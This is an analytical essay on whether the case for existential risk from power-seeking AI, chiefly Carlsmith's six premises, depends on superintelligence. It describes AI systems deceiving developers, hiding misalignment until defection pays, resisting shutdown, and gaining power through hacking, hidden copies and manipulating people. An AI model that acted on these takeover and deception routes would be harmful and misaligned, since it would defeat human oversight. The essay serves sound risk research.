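# Does the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI depend on superintelligence?

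## The six-premise argument and the older case it revised

Existential risk from power-seeking AI is the possibility that people lose control of AI systems they build and permanently lose power to them. Power-seeking means trying to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom of action, which help with almost any goal. An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically and permanently reduces how good humanity's future can be. Extinction is the obvious example, but permanently losing power to AI systems would probably count too.

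Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, built the case for this risk around an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI and capability grows explosively, at least for a time. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, restated the case as six premises without assuming an explosion. Critics, chiefly the philosopher David Thorstad, reply that nobody has shown how systems without vastly superhuman powers could permanently disempower humanity. The question is whether an argument that doesn't need an intelligence explosion still relies, at some step, on the powers an explosion would have supplied.

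### The argument from an intelligence explosion

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine far better than any person at all such activities could therefore design a still better machine, and so on. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats this as a question about returns on investment, asking how much more intelligence a system gets by using the intelligence it has to improve itself.

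Yudkowsky compares the possible returns on intelligence to a nuclear chain reaction, in which k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If k is below one, the reaction dies out. The first man-made reactor, in Chicago in 1942, ran at a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, while in a bomb k may be about 2.3. If the returns on intelligence are like a k below one, self-improvement dies out too. If they are like a k just above one, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, perhaps until it doubles every few months, and people have some chance to react. If they are like a k far above one, there is an intelligence explosion. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI rewrites its own software, buys or steals much more hardware, learns to design proteins, orders them by email from commercial laboratories and uses them to build molecular factories.

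Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defines the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimisation power (design effort, weighted by quality) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). At first people supply nearly all the effort, but after a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it. In one example, people put in a constant effort c, and recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to the system's intelligence I. That gives dI/dt = cI, and Bostrom picks c so that capability doubles every 18 months. At the crossover the system adds its own effort, equal to I, and the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I. Counting from the crossover, capability doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months, although physical limits would stop a real system earlier. This is only an illustration, and Bostrom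 does not rule out a slow rise.

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) disputes growth assumptions of this kind. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Exponential growth is often too slow for that. A thousandfold gain takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years even with a doubling every two years. Defenders of the hypothesis need sustained, faster growth, and Thorstad thinks they need much stronger evidence for it, particularly because good ideas tend to get harder to find. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving on schedule only because of enormous increases in labour and capital.

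That last example may be less damaging than it looks. The improvements continued because the inputs grew, and AI systems that do research and that anyone can copy are an input that could grow very quickly. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, think neither side has made a fully convincing case. They point out that the usual arguments for an intelligence explosion require one amount of intelligence to be a fixed multiple of another, which may not make sense.

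In the older argument, the explosion leads to superintelligence, Bostrom's term for an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. "Strong" superintelligence is vastly beyond the combined abilities of present-day humanity. Bostrom calls the transition from human level to strong superintelligence the take-off, and distinguishes fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries) take-offs.

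The speed of take-off matters because a faster take-off widens the gap between the leading project and its rivals. Bostrom looks at six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the fission bomb and satellite launch, and finds that the runner-up trailed by one to sixty months. A take-off that lasts days would be over before such a runner-up had started. A year-long take-off could have the same result. Suppose each project needs nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months ahead. The leader reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover. It may then have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world completely, and can use it to form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order. The blog Philosophical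 Disquisitions (2014) calls this step the first-mover thesis.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky rely on two further claims to argue that the system's goals could be bad. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not care about people. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as resources and their own survival. For example, an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi has a use for unlimited computing hardware and a reason to get rid of anyone who might switch it off. Yudkowsky adds that human values are too complicated for a simple instruction, such as "make people happy", to capture.

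Without an intelligence explosion, these claims about goals still hold but are much less frightening. As Bostrom writes, "weak agents are easy to control and can do little damage". The explosion gives a system with bad goals abilities far beyond everyone else's, leaves people almost no time to notice and respond, and stops rival systems from catching up. Yudkowsky therefore concludes that plans to restrain or punish AIs will probably fail in the long run, and that the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI could largely determine the future.

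Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs the argument premise by premise. One premise is that an early superintelligence would be clever enough, and have enough physical reach, to take control of any of the earth's resources, people included. Listing this claim about power separately is useful because someone could accept it while believing that superintelligence will arrive without an intelligence explosion.

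### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith splits the conclusion into premises, assigns each a credence (a subjective probability) assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplies the credences. The argument concerns events before 2070 and a class of AI that Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". An APS system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power when done at a high level, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or military and business strategy. It makes and carries out plans to pursue objectives, using a model of the world good enough to represent what would follow from gaining power over people. A system is misaligned when problems with its objectives cause it to behave in ways its designers did not intend.

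| Premise (by 2070) | Credence, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in misaligned ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
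| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in misaligned ways with high impact, say more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking scales up until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. The figures are conditional because the chance that several things all happen equals the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. The 40% for premise 5, the disempowerment premise, is therefore the chance that AI disempowers humanity in a world where APS systems exist, alignment has proved hard, and misaligned systems have already done damage equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas. Someone who thinks that world very unlikely can still accept the 40%. The overall chance of disempowerment by this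 route is the 5.4% in the right-hand column. Multiplying by 5.4% instead of 40% would count doubts about the first four premises twice.

Carlsmith is not confident in these numbers. It is hard to imagine really having learned that the earlier premises are true, and people who avoid very high probabilities will get a lower total with each added premise. To check for this, Carlsmith also ran the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence, since Carlsmith admits to being used to thinking in terms of the six. With pessimistic or optimistic figures for every premise, the total ranges from about 1% to about 40%. The product is also a lower bound, because systems might seize power in ways that don't fit all six premises. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to cover this.

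In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The revised text leaves the six original credences unchanged, so readers can't tell whether the increase came from a higher credence in the disempowerment premise or from something else, such as a forecast of faster AI progress.

### Five kinds of take-off

Carlsmith uses "take-off" more broadly than Bostrom does, for the passage from some level of AI capability to a much higher and riskier one. Writers on AI risk have often had a dramatic take-off in mind, and Carlsmith separates five things they might mean:

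- A fast take-off takes very little time.
- A discontinuous take-off goes much faster than an extrapolation from past trends would have predicted.
- A concentrated take-off leaves one actor or group, possibly a misaligned AI itself, with far more powerful AI capabilities than anyone else.
- In an intelligence explosion, feedback loops driven by AI produce explosive growth in the most advanced capabilities, at least for some period.
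- In recursive self-improvement, one particular system improves itself, then uses its improved abilities to do so again, and keeps going.

A take-off can have some of these features without the others. Suppose that computing power has accumulated in data centres for years, and that human researchers then publish the one missing software idea. Within weeks a dozen companies are running far better systems. This take-off is fast, and most likely discontinuous as well. It isn't concentrated, because everybody has the idea, and it involves no explosion or self-improvement, because people made the discovery. Bostrom calls such a stock of waiting hardware a "hardware overhang", and Carlsmith cites it as a way to get a fast take-off without feedback loops.

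Carlsmith thinks all five can make an important difference to the risk, but he assumes none of them because he thinks serious risk can arise without any of them. The definition of an intelligence explosion here is also much weaker than the singularity hypothesis, because it allows the growth to be brief and to involve many systems and companies. A person could accept everything Thorstad says about growth rates and still expect a short explosion that ends well below superintelligence.

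### Level, speed, process and relative advantage

Much of this debate mixes together four questions: how capable AI systems become, how fast, by what process, and how far ahead of their opponents they are.

Level is about capability alone. The APS standard is fairly low, since it requires superiority only at some set of tasks. Carlsmith set it low on purpose and concedes that it includes some systems that might not be very threatening even in large numbers. Superintelligence is a much higher level. But comparing an AI with individual people can mislead when the struggle is with governments and armies, because an AI could outperform the best individual scientist and still lose to a well-equipped laboratory. A far-superhuman system, by contrast, is an AI or group of AIs that far outperforms the best human organisations, not only the best individuals.

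Speed is the calendar time between one level and the next. Process is whatever moves AI from one level to the next, whether that is ordinary research by people, more hardware, or AI improving AI. Relative advantage depends on the opposition as much as on the system. In Carlsmith's example of hacking, a system may be highly skilled in absolute terms, but its success depends on the defences of its own time, when the defenders will probably have AI too.

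In the older argument, self-improvement produces rapid progress, superintelligence and a large lead over other systems all at once, so it was natural to treat the three as one thing. Bales and colleagues discuss power-seeking and the singularity hypothesis as two arguments that connect in two ways. A power-seeking AI might set off an intelligence explosion to get what it wants, or people might set one off through ordinary AI development and end up with an extremely capable misaligned system. Superintelligence could also arrive without an explosion, for example through forty years of steady human research, and if many companies had such systems, none need be far ahead of the others.

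The five kinds of take-off that Carlsmith declines to assume concern speed, process and the gap between one actor and the rest, so leaving them out does not settle how capable AI systems become. Premise 1 requires only APS systems. Premise 5 requires that misaligned systems together gain enough of an advantage over humanity to disempower it permanently, but the six premises do not specify how capable the systems would have to be by then. Two people could both give premise 5 a credence of 40% while one pictures superintelligences that arrived gradually and the other pictures a very large number of systems only somewhat better than human experts.

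## Carlsmith's case that no intelligence explosion is needed

Carlsmith thinks existential risk from misaligned AI does not require any combination of the five kinds of take-off, though in his experience some people assume it does. He thinks the core of the worry is that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and that agents with problematic objectives might by default have reasons to disempower humans. Neither claim is about fast progress or self-improvement. For his argument to work, he needs a capability threshold that ordinary progress could reach, and an account of how systems above it could take power from people trying to stop them.

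### What an APS system has to be able to do

A system meets the capability condition if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power. It can consist of many smaller systems working together, as long as they automate those tasks more or less fully. For example, a collection of narrow programs that together did all the work of a research laboratory would qualify, even if no single program could.

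Carlsmith says that meeting the APS condition doesn't require human-level AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. The first two terms are vague. "Human-level AI" can mean a system that is in some general sense as intelligent as a person, or one that can do whatever a given person can do. Carlsmith prefers a third meaning, a level of automation at which unaided machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some people use "AGI" as a synonym for human-level AI, and others use it for a human-like ability to learn. A system that was better than anyone at hacking and persuasion but very bad at chemistry could meet the APS condition without being superintelligent or able to replace most workers.

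Carlsmith's standard example of the planning condition is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. The game-playing programs AlphaGo and MuZero count as planners, but thermostats don't. Writing an excellent business plan on request isn't enough to make a language model a planner, because the model would have to choose its output to promote objectives of its own.

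AlphaGo fails the last condition, strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only a Go board. A strategically aware system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off, and it would use the answers in its plans. None of the conditions requires a system to modify itself or to keep learning after deployment, so an APS system could be unable to improve itself in the way Yudkowsky's scenario describes.

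Carlsmith concentrates on planners because they would resist correction. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI system would work against people's efforts to contain it. The harm from a system with no tendency to seek power is more easily limited by the power it already has, and the system won't try to keep that power when people step in. It is then hard to see why people would fail to contain the problem before it became existential.

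### A necessary condition more than a sufficient one

The capability condition is meant to identify systems whose power-seeking is worth taking seriously. Carlsmith says he errs toward a condition that is necessary for danger rather than sufficient. Systems that fall short of it probably would not lead to disempowerment, but some that meet it may not be very threatening. He has yet to hear of a threshold that is both necessary and sufficient, and doubts that there is one. Part of the difficulty is that how much power a skill brings can change a great deal as technology and society change.

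The choice of threshold affects the later premises too. A low threshold makes premise 1 more probable but includes weaker systems, and Carlsmith tells readers to bear this in mind when they assign probabilities. If AI had only a 40% chance of reaching some stricter threshold by 2070, instead of 65%, the overall risk would still be about 5% if the other five premises multiplied to 13% instead of 8%. They might well do so, because the systems would be more dangerous. The low threshold in premise 1 is therefore not evidence that systems just above it could take over the world.

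In a talk to a Harvard student group in March 2022, Carlsmith described advanced capability more loosely, as "powerful enough to be dangerous if they go wrong". That sounds like a sufficient condition, which the written definition doesn't support. But in the same talk he said it was "an extra step" for serious failures to grow into the disempowerment of the whole species, which fits the written definition better.

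### Eleven factors in a struggle for power

Carlsmith lists eleven factors that could affect how much power a misaligned system gains. He offers them as illustrations, partly to make the idea concrete and partly to show that even very capable systems may face important constraints.

| Factor | How it could help a misaligned system | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Capability enhancement | The system gains new skills or improves the ones it has | This can take computing power, data and trial and error, some of it in the physical world. If the original training was very expensive, further training may be too |
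| Secrecy | People don't know that there is anything to stop | Governments, companies, laboratories and banks will probably be monitoring, and research or manufacturing can need conspicuous facilities |
| Hacking | The system steals money and information, or takes over computers and automated equipment | Success depends on the defences of the time |
| Computing power | The system runs faster or in many copies, or trains new AI systems | Other users may want the same computers, and a chip factory costs billions of dollars |
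| Money | The system steals, invests, sells goods and services, or influences rich people | The amount depends on its starting position, its abilities and its competitors |
| Automated infrastructure | The system controls factories, laboratories, vehicles or weapons without needing human workers | Much depends on how far automation has gone, especially in general-purpose robots and flexible manufacturing |
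| Human labour | The system pays, persuades, deceives or threatens people into working for it | Much depends on how easily it can do this, and on what work still needs people |
| Social influence | The system manipulates politics, law or research, weakens institutions, or backs particular politicians, companies or armed groups | Carlsmith gives no separate limit |
| Technology development | The system invents better hardware, manufacturing methods or weapons | Some science needs laboratories, workers, physical experiments and time |
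| Coordination | Copies of a system share information and act together better than human groups can | Carlsmith gives no separate limit |
| Destructive capacity | The system uses or threatens to use weapons, or attacks supplies of food, water and energy | People have advantages too, since they built the world's infrastructure for their own use |

Some of these factors would help with others. A system good at hacking could take over computers, run more copies of itself on them, use the copies to earn money, and pay people to do physical work. No step in that sequence requires an intelligence explosion. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) pointed out that all eleven factors except destructive capacity would also be relevant to a small group of people in control of advanced AI.

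Some of the advantages come from being software, so a system wouldn't need extraordinary intelligence to have them. Carlsmith points out that in a war, misaligned systems might lack the "return address" that makes a threat of retaliation work. Biological weapons wouldn't harm them, and they might hide back-up copies of themselves. These are probably the best items on the list for arguing that moderately superhuman systems could be dangerous.

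But most of the limits concern time, physical resources and opposition, which matter less the more capable a system is. A vastly superhuman system might need very few experiments to invent a new weapon, while a system only somewhat better than the best engineers would need laboratories, staff and probably years. Carlsmith warns against equating "better than human" with "arbitrarily capable", and says misaligned APS systems could fall anywhere in between. But he doesn't estimate how capable a system, or a large number of systems, would have to be to win.

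The same reader also complained that the draft called for more on premise 5, a key premise, because it hadn't explained how power-seeking would scale up, disempower everyone and become permanent. Carlsmith agreed that the document "could benefit from more about premise 5" and said he would consider adding some. The 2022 revision still has a list of eleven factors rather than a worked-out scenario leading from the first theft or break-in to permanent disempowerment.

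### Disempowerment by many systems at once

Carlsmith thinks the older argument, in which one system or project gets far ahead of the rest and takes control of the world, is too narrow. Premise 5 is about whether nearly all humans permanently lose power, and they could lose it to many AI systems with similar capabilities that compete, bargain and cooperate. Bostrom calls a world without a single dominant agent "multipolar". Carlsmith compares people in such a world to chimpanzees today. No single person or institution rules the world, but chimpanzees are still powerless compared with humans.

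This is a large part of why Carlsmith can do without a concentrated take-off. If humans can lose out to a whole population of systems, an argument for AI risk doesn't have to show that the leader would stay ahead of its rivals. He gives two conditions under which the human position would seem "tenuous" to him, whatever kind of take-off had come before:

- Basically all of the most capable APS systems are seeking power in misaligned ways.
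- These systems drive and control most scientific, technological and economic growth.

The first could happen if every developer relied on similar methods and nobody had found a way to keep highly capable systems aligned without making them less competitive. The second could happen peacefully. Carlsmith says misaligned systems' main route to power might involve selling valuable goods and services, with people handing over more and more of the economy because the systems do the work well.

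Carlsmith illustrates the pressure to use AI that might seek power with a thought experiment. Scientists breed chimpanzees that are considerably more intelligent than people, keep them in a laboratory, and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, cure cancer and devise military strategies, but they don't care about being helpful and would seize power if that got them more food. When there is a pandemic or an election, somebody will want to use them, and politicians, companies and armies that refuse will lose to those that don't. The chimpanzees gain influence around the world because people keep giving it to them, and eventually some are in a position to gain by seizing power.

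The story plausibly describes how people might hand over control gradually. But its second condition already has misaligned systems running most of the economy, so it isn't surprising that people would be in trouble. It is harder to explain why people would let things go that far when they could see some of the systems misbehaving. The comparison with real chimpanzees is also weaker than it first appears. Carlsmith himself remarks that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. A lead in intelligence doesn't always bring control, and the lead in his thought experiment is substantial.

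Humans might also keep some power. If a system had made so many copies of itself that only shutting down the internet would get rid of them, people might compromise with it or try to confine it to one area of activity. Carlsmith calls such situations "quite dire" and doubts that they would be stable, because a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power and would keep getting opportunities to take it.

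### Why warnings might not be enough

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic. They would then presumably stop building systems that keep failing in the same horrible way. Carlsmith accepts part of this argument. He expects "warning shots", in which people catch fairly weak systems lying to them, breaking out of a contained environment or getting access to resources without permission. He thinks early warning shots are valuable because weak systems are easier to control and researchers have more time to learn from what happened. But he thinks relying on warning shots is overoptimistic, even when progress is slow.

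Developers may fix a system's behaviour without fixing the cause. If they penalise a system whenever they catch it lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect, and the training may even teach it which lies those are. Developers would then catch fewer lies, just as they would if they had fixed the cause.

Warning shots may also become rarer as systems become more capable, whether or not alignment has improved, because better planners can better predict which attempts to gain power people would notice and stop. Developers might then conclude that the earlier misbehaviour came from stupidity that newer systems have outgrown. Carlsmith adds that a system may need much the same understanding to see the benefits of gaining power as to see the consequences of getting caught. In that case, the period of open misbehaviour could be short, or might never happen, even if general capabilities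 improved slowly. This point is the strongest reason here to think that the risk does not depend on fast progress, because it explains why years of extra time might produce little useful evidence.

The same thing could happen after deployment. A misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for years because open power-seeking wasn't yet worth the risk. Then other systems might cause enough disruption to make the risk worth taking, and several apparently reliable systems could turn against people at around the same time.

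Finally, people may understand the problem and continue anyway. Some developers will think the risk is smaller than others do, or will accept more of it for profit, power or a competitive advantage. If safe systems cost more or work less well, a disadvantage that Carlsmith and others call an alignment tax, cautious developers will fall behind unless all developers coordinate. The defence would also be weaker, because the people trying to use well-behaved AI against misbehaving AI would have the less capable systems.

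Carlsmith compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s. More than thirty years after that, the problem was still getting worse. He admits that the cases differ, notably in that harm from AI could be more immediate and direct, and easier to trace to whoever caused it. This difference is significant because people tend to respond faster to a disaster with an obvious culprit. Carlsmith himself notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build much less nuclear power, probably less than they should have, and that people have refrained from cloning human beings for mainly ethical reasons. A frightening enough AI failure might likewise lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements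 or large-scale bans that would have seemed out of the question a year earlier.

### How Carlsmith gets to 40%

Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 is a judgement about how these considerations balance, and several of them favour humanity. He concedes that a system that outperforms the best individual workers, even by a wide margin, may not outperform the best human organisations, which would have the best available technology, including AI systems that behave as intended. A misaligned system might also have to compete with other misaligned systems with different goals. He thinks success in seizing power, especially on a very large scale, is not "at all a foregone conclusion". In the discussion of the draft, he gave the limits on what systems with "lopsided/non-crazily-powerful capabilities" could do as one reason for his low overall estimate.

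However, Carlsmith's 40% estimate for disempowerment assumes that much has already gone wrong, including the trillion dollars of damage in premise 4. Given only the first three premises, his estimates give a 26% chance (65% × 40%) that the damage occurs and then leads to disempowerment. Learning that the damage has occurred raises that chance to 40%.

Carlsmith's reasons for doubting premise 4 explain the increase. He gives a 35% chance that such damage doesn't happen, mainly because people might respond adequately to the warning shots, the systems might have limited abilities or short time horizons, and everyone involved has strong reasons to avoid it. Once the damage has happened, those hopes have largely failed. Dangerous systems are in use, and the people in charge either didn't see the problem coming or couldn't stop one another from taking the risk. Carlsmith thinks things would then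 be "looking dire", though the world might still respond adequately.

The amount of damage is weaker evidence than the pattern of failure behind it. Carlsmith cites estimates of about $770 billion for the Chernobyl disaster and about $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States alone, and neither came close to disempowering humanity. The trillion dollars is also a combined figure, so many separate systems could reach it through a long run of thefts and frauds without any of them being able to defeat a government. Carlsmith stresses that there is a very big difference between that much damage and the complete disempowerment of humanity.

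He says this difference matters most when take-off is slow. Rapid progress gives people less experience with failures, less time to correct them and more general upheaval. As in Bostrom's argument, rapid progress also makes a short lead more valuable.

Carlsmith's 40% is an average over fast and slow take-offs, because he neither assumes an intelligence explosion nor excludes one. He calls the plausibility of very rapid progress driven by automated AI research "a very open question". He doesn't give a separate figure for slow take-offs, which would presumably be lower.

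### The version published in 2025

In March 2023 Carlsmith (2023) announced that he had finished a shorter version of the report, less than half the length of the original. It was published in 2025 as *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Hilary Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. The chapter's estimate of the risk is above 10%, in line with his update of May 2022.

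The capability standard is unchanged, and the argument for disempowerment is essentially the same. Efforts at correction might fail because capabilities grow too quickly, systems hide their misalignment, or people respond to the warning shots too slowly or too superficially. The chapter is a condensed version and doesn't include the fuller defence of premise 5 that the reader of the draft asked for.

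The chapter words the premises a little more loosely than the 2021 report. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes the list directly from the chapter, adding labels and dropping the condition that the earlier premises hold. In this form, premise 1 is about "relevantly powerful and agentic AI systems", premise 4 mentions high-impact power-seeking without the trillion-dollar figure, and premise 5 is that the problem "will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity". The 2021 report's abstract uses almost the same phrases, so they don't mark a change of position. Thorstad describes the 2021 argument as a slightly expanded version of the later one.

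The shorter wording makes it easier to direct an objection at the wrong premise. Thorstad mentions that one could resist premise 1 by doubting that people could build systems "powerful enough to disempower humanity by 2070". But on Carlsmith's definition, premise 1 doesn't require systems that powerful. Someone could accept it completely and still doubt that APS systems, even in large numbers, could defeat the rest of the world, and that doubt counts against premise 5.

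## The objection that weaker systems could not disempower humanity

Thorstad writes in the 2024 paper that if the singularity hypothesis is improbable, as he has argued, efforts to argue for AI risk without it are "in general to be commended", and he names Carlsmith's report as one of them. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky relied heavily on the hypothesis, and Thorstad thinks anyone who drops it has to explain more fully how an AI could come to dominate the world, how it could cause an existential catastrophe at all, and why anyone should act on the problem now.

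### Dominance and urgency

When powerful systems emerge slowly, rival projects have more time to compete and people have more time to react, so it is harder to show that one system could form a singleton. Carlsmith answers that people could lose power to many competing systems. Aschenbrenner (2021), one of the reviewers Open Philanthropy asked to comment on Carlsmith's draft, argued in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that misaligned systems would keep one another in check, as nations and companies do today. Carlsmith replied with a toy example in which several very powerful systems each try to maximise clicks on a different website. The systems are similar enough in power to hold one another in check, but humans and their institutions can no longer compete with any of them.

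The example shows that people can lose power without any one system becoming dominant. But it starts with systems that outclass every human institution, so it can't help show that weaker systems could also disempower humanity.

Thorstad argues that a distant threat is a poor reason to act today. Safety research on present systems might be useless for whatever replaces them, just as methods for old logic-based expert systems might be useless for deep learning. Later generations will also know more and have more money, and if all goes well, they will need to spend less of it on urgent problems such as extreme poverty.

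Some forecasts now predict highly capable AI too soon for this objection to matter much. *AI 2027* (April 2025), from the AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which AI surpasses the best human AI researchers in 2027. If that is even roughly right, we cannot leave the problem to a later generation, and the dangerous systems will probably be closely related to present ones.

Defenders of Carlsmith's argument should still be careful about relying on such forecasts. The scenario in *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up AI research, which is the sort of feedback loop Carlsmith declines to assume. This assumption is much weaker than the sustained, accelerating growth that Thorstad disputes, but Carlsmith's argument does not otherwise include it. Urgency also affects only when to act, since the arrival of a system in 2027 instead of 2060 doesn't show that it could defeat everybody else.

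### Superpowers and "more mundane abilities"

The third question, ability, is the most serious for Carlsmith. Bostrom credits superintelligence with "cognitive superpowers". Thorstad says Carlsmith replaces these with "more mundane abilities", such as hacking, financial resources, coordination, social influence and access to weapons. He thinks Carlsmith would need a much longer and more detailed argument than anyone has given to show how such abilities could lead to existential catastrophe. An AI might cause financial disasters, manipulate people or misfire weapons without coming anywhere near destroying humanity or permanently limiting its potential. He adds in a footnote that Carlsmith does not argue extensively that these powers would allow AI systems to disempower humanity permanently by 2070.

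Thorstad claims that an argument is missing, not that superintelligence is logically part of Carlsmith's premises or that weaker systems could never take over. The two mostly agree on this narrow point, because Carlsmith had already conceded, in the discussion of the draft, that premise 5 could do with more support.

The contrast between superpowers and mundane abilities is less sharp than it sounds. Bostrom's superpowers include hacking, social manipulation and technology research, which count as superpowers because of how well the system does them. Carlsmith doesn't specify how well a system must do such things. Thorstad's examples also omit two of Carlsmith's eleven factors, capability enhancement and technology development, which are the most likely to give a mundane system more than mundane abilities. Carlsmith makes both conditional on things like time, laboratories and computing power,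 so a defender can't rely on them without addressing those conditions.

Thorstad says the problem arises insofar as an argument envisions "less radically powerful agents". Someone can reject the singularity hypothesis without envisioning such agents, because its advocates have such extreme levels of intelligence in mind. Thorstad quotes Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set a minimum target of two to three orders of magnitude above the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. AI could fall well short of both levels and still be much better than any government or company at most of what they do. It could also develop to that point over several decades. The evidence that good ideas get harder to find counts against a quick rise to the level of Chalmers's machine. It counts less against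 a gradual rise to a lower level, and has little bearing on what systems could do once they reached it.

Thorstad, who also reviewed the draft of Carlsmith's report, gave premise 5 a credence of 0.5%, while Carlsmith gives it 40%. The lack of a strong argument for a claim is a good reason not to be confident that it is true, but it justifies near certainty that the claim is false only if the claim was very improbable to begin with.

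Thorstad holds that extraordinary claims, meaning those with a low prior probability, require extraordinary evidence, and he applies this rule to the singularity hypothesis. The permanent disempowerment of humanity is extraordinary in this sense when considered without any background assumptions. But premise 5 assumes that alignment has proved hard and that misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and it is much less clear that the prior is low under those conditions. Showing that disempowerment is very unlikely, rather than merely unproven, takes positive reasons. Thorstad gives two in the 2024 paper: slow progress gives people time to respond, and humanity is very hard to destroy.

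### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Thorstad uses nuclear weapons to show how hard it would be to cause an existential catastrophe. Citing Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, he writes that people increasingly agree that even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon to try to kill everyone would probably fall far short of one. If the whole world's arsenal isn't enough, it is hard to see why a rogue AI with only part of it would do better.

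Carlsmith's report, written three years earlier, contains a reply, although it concerns nuclear contamination. He distinguishes contamination from a power-seeking system, and the same distinction applies to warheads. A warhead explodes once, whereas an agent that wanted to disempower humanity could find out who had survived, change its plan and try again, and keep doing so for decades. Carlsmith thinks pathogens, computer viruses and "grey goo" (hypothetical machines that copy themselves out of control) are closer comparisons because they spread actively, but they still lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence. Thorstad's example does include an agent, whoever fires the missiles, but that person cannot continue the attack once the missiles are used up.

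Persistence helps a rogue system more the harder it is for people to get rid of that system. Suppose that each year the system has a chance p of taking over for good, people have a chance q of getting rid of it for good, and otherwise things carry on as before. The chance that the system ever takes over is then p/(p + q). To use invented numbers, if p is 1% and q is 19%, that chance is 5%. If the system hides so well that q is also 1%, the chance rises to 50%.

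A system doesn't necessarily need great intelligence to keep q low, since software can hide copies of itself. But greater intelligence would help, and Carlsmith appeals to it when he points out that contamination, besides having no aim of spreading, isn't more intelligent than the people containing it. His reply is therefore strongest for systems that can outthink their opponents, which the systems in Thorstad's objection perhaps cannot do.

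The nuclear comparison is also limited because it measures how hard humanity is to destroy, and disempowerment doesn't require destruction. If AI systems ran the armed forces and most of the economy, they could take control and leave nearly everyone alive. We can't judge how difficult that would be from the size of the world's nuclear arsenal.

In the 2026 paper, Thorstad cites work by Adam Bales that separates three notions of disempowerment and argues that many forms of it could fall well short of existential catastrophe. For example, people might lose control of some industries, or have to bargain with AI systems over some decisions. Weaker systems could most plausibly bring about these milder forms. But if premise 5 becomes easier to satisfy because "disempowerment" means something milder, Carlsmith's 95% for premise 6 is too high.

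### What it means to say that the argument depends on superintelligence

A critic could mean several things by this. The boldest claim is that one of the premises can't be true unless superintelligent systems exist. A critic could also allow that the premises might all be true without superintelligence, but deny that anyone can justify a credence like 40% without it. Or the critic could mean that readers picture a superintelligence when they get to premise 5, and are persuaded by that image when the argument alone wouldn't persuade them.

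The claim that premise 5 entails smarter-than-human AI is false. Under premise 5, misaligned power-seeking will scale "in aggregate" until it permanently disempowers almost everyone, but the premise doesn't specify how. Palace guards can depose a king without being cleverer than he is, because they are inside the palace and have the weapons. If governments had put AI systems in charge of their armies and power stations, those systems might take over from a similar position. That may be unlikely, but it isn't contradictory. Premise 5 doesn't entail far-superhuman systems either, since the advantage could come from position or numbers.

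The claim about justification is much closer to what Thorstad published, though still stronger. He says Carlsmith hasn't given the argument, which leaves open that somebody could. Aschenbrenner made a related charge in the review, that scenarios of AI doom rely on one of two specific premises, either that many systems deceive people in a correlated way over a long period or that there is "foom" (slang for a sudden intelligence explosion). Otherwise, Aschenbrenner expected competition and correction to work about as well on AI as they do on other badly behaved agents, such as hostile states.

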